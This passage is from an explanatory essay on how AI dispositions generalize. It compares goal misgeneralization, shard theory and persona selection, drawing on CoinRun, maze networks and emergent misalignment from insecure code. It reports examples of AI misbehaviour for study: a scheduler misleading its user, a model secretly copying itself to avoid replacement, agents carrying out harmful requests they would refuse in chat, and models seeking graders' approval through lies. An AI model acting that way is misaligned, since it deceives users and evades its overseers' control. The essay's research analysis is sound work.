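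If the clean data are unrelated, q is zero and they don't help. The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. With math problems as the clean data, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 6.0%, no higher than with bad examples alone. With general instructions as the clean data, it was 9.7%, so even loosely related data may have some effect. The formula doesn't explain every case, because another model learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 bad examples without any clean data. The language-model experiments covered only two small models.

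Clean data can weaken conditional misbehavior if the clean examples also contain the cue. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) kept an inoculation prompt in place but replaced 5 to 50% of the bad answers under it with clean ones. This reduced the unwanted behavior under that prompt in every setup. The prompt was a less reliable sign of a bad answer here than in Clarke's data, where it appeared only with bad answers.

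## Do dispositions generalize the way skills do?

Dispositions, like skills, often carry over to some new situations and not to others, but this resemblance doesn't show that the same thing is happening inside the network. The argument for a close parallel has three premises:

1. The same training process shapes skills and dispositions.
2. Training covers only some of the situations a model will meet.
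3. The cheapest solution that fits the training data need not be the one the developers intended.

If all three hold, a model that was honest throughout training may have learned something narrower than honesty.

### How well the premises hold

Training for honesty and training for arithmetic adjust the same weights, but the feedback differs. A program can check a sum, but people or other models have to judge whether an answer was honest, and they may reward one that merely pleases them. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) classify feedback that rewards the wrong behavior as a separate problem, specification gaming. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct, but the training examples fit more than one goal.

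Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem for dispositions than for arithmetic, because a developer can draw sums at random from a table of 8,100 but has no such table of situations that call for honesty. Shah and colleagues also point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. They imagine an AI scheduler trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user, Alice, met her friends in restaurants. It might learn to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings the way Alice prefers. During the pandemic, it would then keep suggesting restaurants, and might even mislead her about the infection risk to get her to agree.

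Experiments support the premise about simple solutions, but they differ in how broadly the models generalized. The model that learned to box its answers to math problems mostly learned a narrower rule than its trainers wanted, while models trained on bad medical advice learned a broader one. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't predict which goal a model will learn, only that more than one is possible.

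The analogy therefore gives a reason to expect partial generalization, but it does not predict what form that generalization will take. Researchers have proposed three more specific accounts, in which training produces a single unintended goal, a collection of separate tendencies, or a character.

### A goal that happened to fit

The best-known example of an unintended goal comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021). The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right end, usually ignoring the coin.

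The agent might have learned to go right or to go to the wall. To find out which, the researchers let it pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. The agent's second component, the critic, estimates future reward and guides the training of the component that acts. The critic had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them.

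A wrong goal is different from incompetence, and Langosco and colleagues propose a way to distinguish them. They compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

- pursuit of a goal: p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals R;
- a fixed habit: p(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible habits d.

Here η gives the prior probability of each goal or habit. If the agent earns little reward but a goal explains its path better than a habit does, it has learned the wrong goal. In a small grid world, one path led to the place where the goal had been during training. The path's negative log probability (lower means more probable) was 14.1 if the agent was pursuing a goal and 30 if it was following a habit. For an agent that got stuck after starting from a new position, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favors a habit. The calculation quickly becomes impractical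 as environments get larger.

Shah and colleagues extend the idea to models trained without rewards. By their definition, a model has misgeneralized its goal if it could easily do the intended task but its behavior fits a different goal, whether or not it represents that goal internally. They gave the language model Gopher ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknowns, in which the model asked for each unknown value before answering. They then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, and it replied, "What's 6?"

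On this account, a model in situations far from its training competently and consistently pursues the wrong goal, which can be worse than acting confused. In another of Shah's examples, an agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random.

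But some agents were only partly wrong. One earned rewards for collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after most of the monsters were gone, but it also collected some apples. Shah and colleagues place its goal between "always prefer shields" and the intended "prefer shields when there are monsters".

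### Many tendencies with separate triggers

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, describes values as many separate influences on decisions, called shards, that activate in particular contexts, rather than as a single goal. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so it strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, and over time the person develops a friendship shard. According to *Shard Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, each reward makes a shard more likely to activate in similar contexts.

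Pope expects the same of neural networks, because he thinks people and language models learn in much the same way, mostly by predicting what comes next and partly from rewards. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he also doubted that any method could train a system toward an arbitrary goal. He noted that minimizing prediction error isn't GPT-4's goal, even though its training did exactly that.

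If dispositions are shards, a model's behavior in an unfamiliar situation depends on which shards the situation activates. This is similar to a bag of heuristics, except that each shard promotes an action instead of an answer.

A good test is a maze-solving network from Langosco's study, which was trained with the cheese always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, put the cheese anywhere and examined about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. Always guessing that it would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. Predicting its choice from three distances was right 82.4% of the time, with 38% fewer errors.

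The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is hard to reconcile with a single goal. It remained even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps to the cheese. An agent that weighed the cheese against the corner should choose based on the number of steps, because it can't walk through walls. The result makes more sense if seeing cheese nearby activates a tendency to go for it.

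Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels inside the network that tracked the cheese's location. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The network's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Changing just one of 32,768 values could draw the network toward some chosen spots but not others. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network probably had other cheese-seeking circuits. These results come from small networks trained only on mazes, and the three distances left 17.6% of the choices unexplained.

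### A character learned from text

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people, fictional characters and AI systems during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. To predict the effect of training on a particular answer to a request, they ask what sort of character would give that answer, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

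This explains why training on insecure code can make a model misaligned in general, since someone who secretly adds security flaws is probably malicious or careless in other ways too. It also explains why insecure code has a weaker effect when the user asked for it.

Another experiment they cite is harder to explain in terms of rewarded tendencies. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. The model had learned a fact about a character and acted on it without any practice that could have strengthened the behavior.

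On this account, traits that go together in people and in fiction should also generalize together in a model, even to situations unlike its training. But the account is flexible enough to explain odd answers too. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was, answered that it wasn't, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed. If any odd answer can be explained this way, few answers can be evidence against the account.

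They are also unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant explains. Suppose that a model can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events up to 2020, and that developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to imitate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Its answers in training would be the same either way, but we would have reason to expect lies about other subjects only if it had learned to imitate the lying Alice.

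One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. In a message to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a user said they would ask for help with a probability problem if a coin landed heads and with poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In 50 variations of this test, the pretrained model that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was built from typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

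### Where the comparison with arithmetic breaks down

Every sum has one correct answer, so a tester can recognize any departure from the rule, but good conduct usually fits several rules. An honest assistant might be following a rule against stating falsehoods or a rule against leaving anyone with a false belief, and these rules differ when an answer is true but misleading. Langosco and colleagues created a similar ambiguity by training an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. When they later had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the developers cared about the shape rather than the color.

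Wrong answers also get corrected more readily than wrong values. If a model misses a carry while preparing a budget, the totals won't match, which may lead it to look for the mistake. A model that has learned to please people instead of informing them may never get such a signal, because its users are pleased. Some alignment researchers conclude that a capable system would repair flaws in its skills but not in its values, because it would use its existing values to decide what to change. They add that almost any training task rewards competence, whereas rewarding concern for people takes carefully designed feedback. Misled users can still complain and developers can retrain the model, but someone has to notice the problem first.

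Reflection could make partial generalization less stable for values than for skills. Suppose a model is truthful with people but deceives other AI agents. If it notices the inconsistency, it might decide to be truthful with everyone, or conclude that truthfulness is only a convention for talking to people. Its training examples fit both conclusions, so a small difference in its reasoning could have a large effect on its behavior. Shard theory also allows for such changes, and the LessWrong page suggests that people's values may change during moral reflection because their shards negotiate with one another. This remains an argument rather than an experimental result, and it matters most for systems that can act on their conclusions about themselves.

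One reply is that broader training can rule out many unintended solutions. In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. In the maze, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent learned the right goal after it continued learning, without rewards, on levels where the coin had moved. But developers can use these remedies only if they know what to vary or have access to the new situations. They can easily think to move a coin, but Alice's developers would have had to anticipate a pandemic.

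Another reply is that language models already have many of the concepts they need. The CoinRun agent had to learn what a coin was, and going right may have been easier to learn. A pretrained language model already has a concept of honesty, so it may learn the intended rule easily. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse existing structures, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different animals. But human writing also describes people who are honest only when someone might check, and a model may learn that rule just as easily. The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* suggest that explanations can help a model learn the intended rule.

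Pretrained concepts may also matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, so goal-directed behavior can develop without a human character behind it. Marks and colleagues saw no sign during 2025 that their account was becoming less accurate, but they think this could happen in the future.

### New situations and new software

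*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes two easily confused kinds of generalization, to new situations and to new scaffolds. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a language model. A model might behave well on an unfamiliar topic in a chat but badly on a familiar topic when it works as an agent.

A questionnaire might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in the same situation might learn about the replacement from an email among unrelated messages, and it would have to notice the opportunity to copy itself without being asked. It could also take many steps, see the result of each one and store plans in memory. Good answers to the questionnaire may therefore reveal little about how the agent would act.

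Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which language models usually refused harmful requests in chats but often carried them out as agents, even without any trick to get around their safety training. They describe the evidence as preliminary, and some of it concerns what models can do rather than what they tend to do. For example, a model with tools answered 27.3% of time-related questions correctly, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without them.

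Researchers must keep the situation the same to isolate the effect of a scaffold. Kutasov and colleagues came close when they added useless tools to chat exercises, though they also varied the background instructions. Skills similarly depend on format, as Llama-3-8B's multiplication results showed. Training a disposition with one scaffold helps only if the disposition carries over to other scaffolds, because outside developers can put a released model into software its makers have never seen.

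### What would tell the accounts apart

The three accounts make different predictions about situations far from training.

| What training produced | Expected behavior far from training | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| One unintended goal | The model pursues the same end, by new means if necessary | The end changes with incidental details |
| Many separate tendencies | The model behaves as it did in the training contexts that the situation resembles | Untrained traits change together in unfamiliar contexts |
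| A character | Traits that go together in people and fiction appear together | Traits appear in combinations that fit no plausible character |

For small agents trained from scratch, the evidence suggests that goals depend on context. The CoinRun agent very consistently pursued a substitute for the coin, but its critic had learned a different substitute, and the maze network switched between two goals.

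In language models, persona selection best explains why bad behavior spreads to subjects that have little in common with the training data. The "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o supports this account. So does Anthropic's sabotage test, where changing the AI's name had an effect that is hard to explain by a fixed goal.

Separate tendencies better explain the uneven spread. In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, different kinds of misbehavior often changed by different amounts, and some models misbehaved only when a prompt contained a cue from their training. The probit law that Mukherjee and colleagues found fits both accounts, because a gradual increase could come from a strengthening tendency or from a character that the model adopts increasingly often.

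The accounts can also be combined. For instance, a cue might determine which character the model imitates. Researchers can test a combined account only if they say in advance which cues should matter, because otherwise it could explain almost any pattern after the fact.

A more decisive experiment would reward a model for honesty in a few contexts and then test it in very different ones. If the model also became better at keeping promises, which training never rewarded, that would suggest it had learned a character rather than separate tendencies. Greater honesty only in contexts similar to the training ones would favor separate tendencies. If the model had instead learned to seek its graders' approval, it should lie in any context where a lie would earn more approval than the truth.
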